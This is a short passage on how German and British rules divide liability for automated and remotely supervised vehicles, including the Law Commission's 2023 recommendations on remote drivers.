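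The rules also divide liability differently. Germany requires a vehicle's owner to insure the technical supervisor as well as the vehicle. Britain's act makes a company responsible for how its automated vehicles drive. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, recommended that remote drivers should not be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection. It also recommended banning people abroad from remotely driving vehicles in Britain, because British courts would struggle to enforce the law against them. These rules and recommendations do not settle how liability is divided when the equipment works, no alert sounds and a supervisor with many vehicles is looking at a different one.
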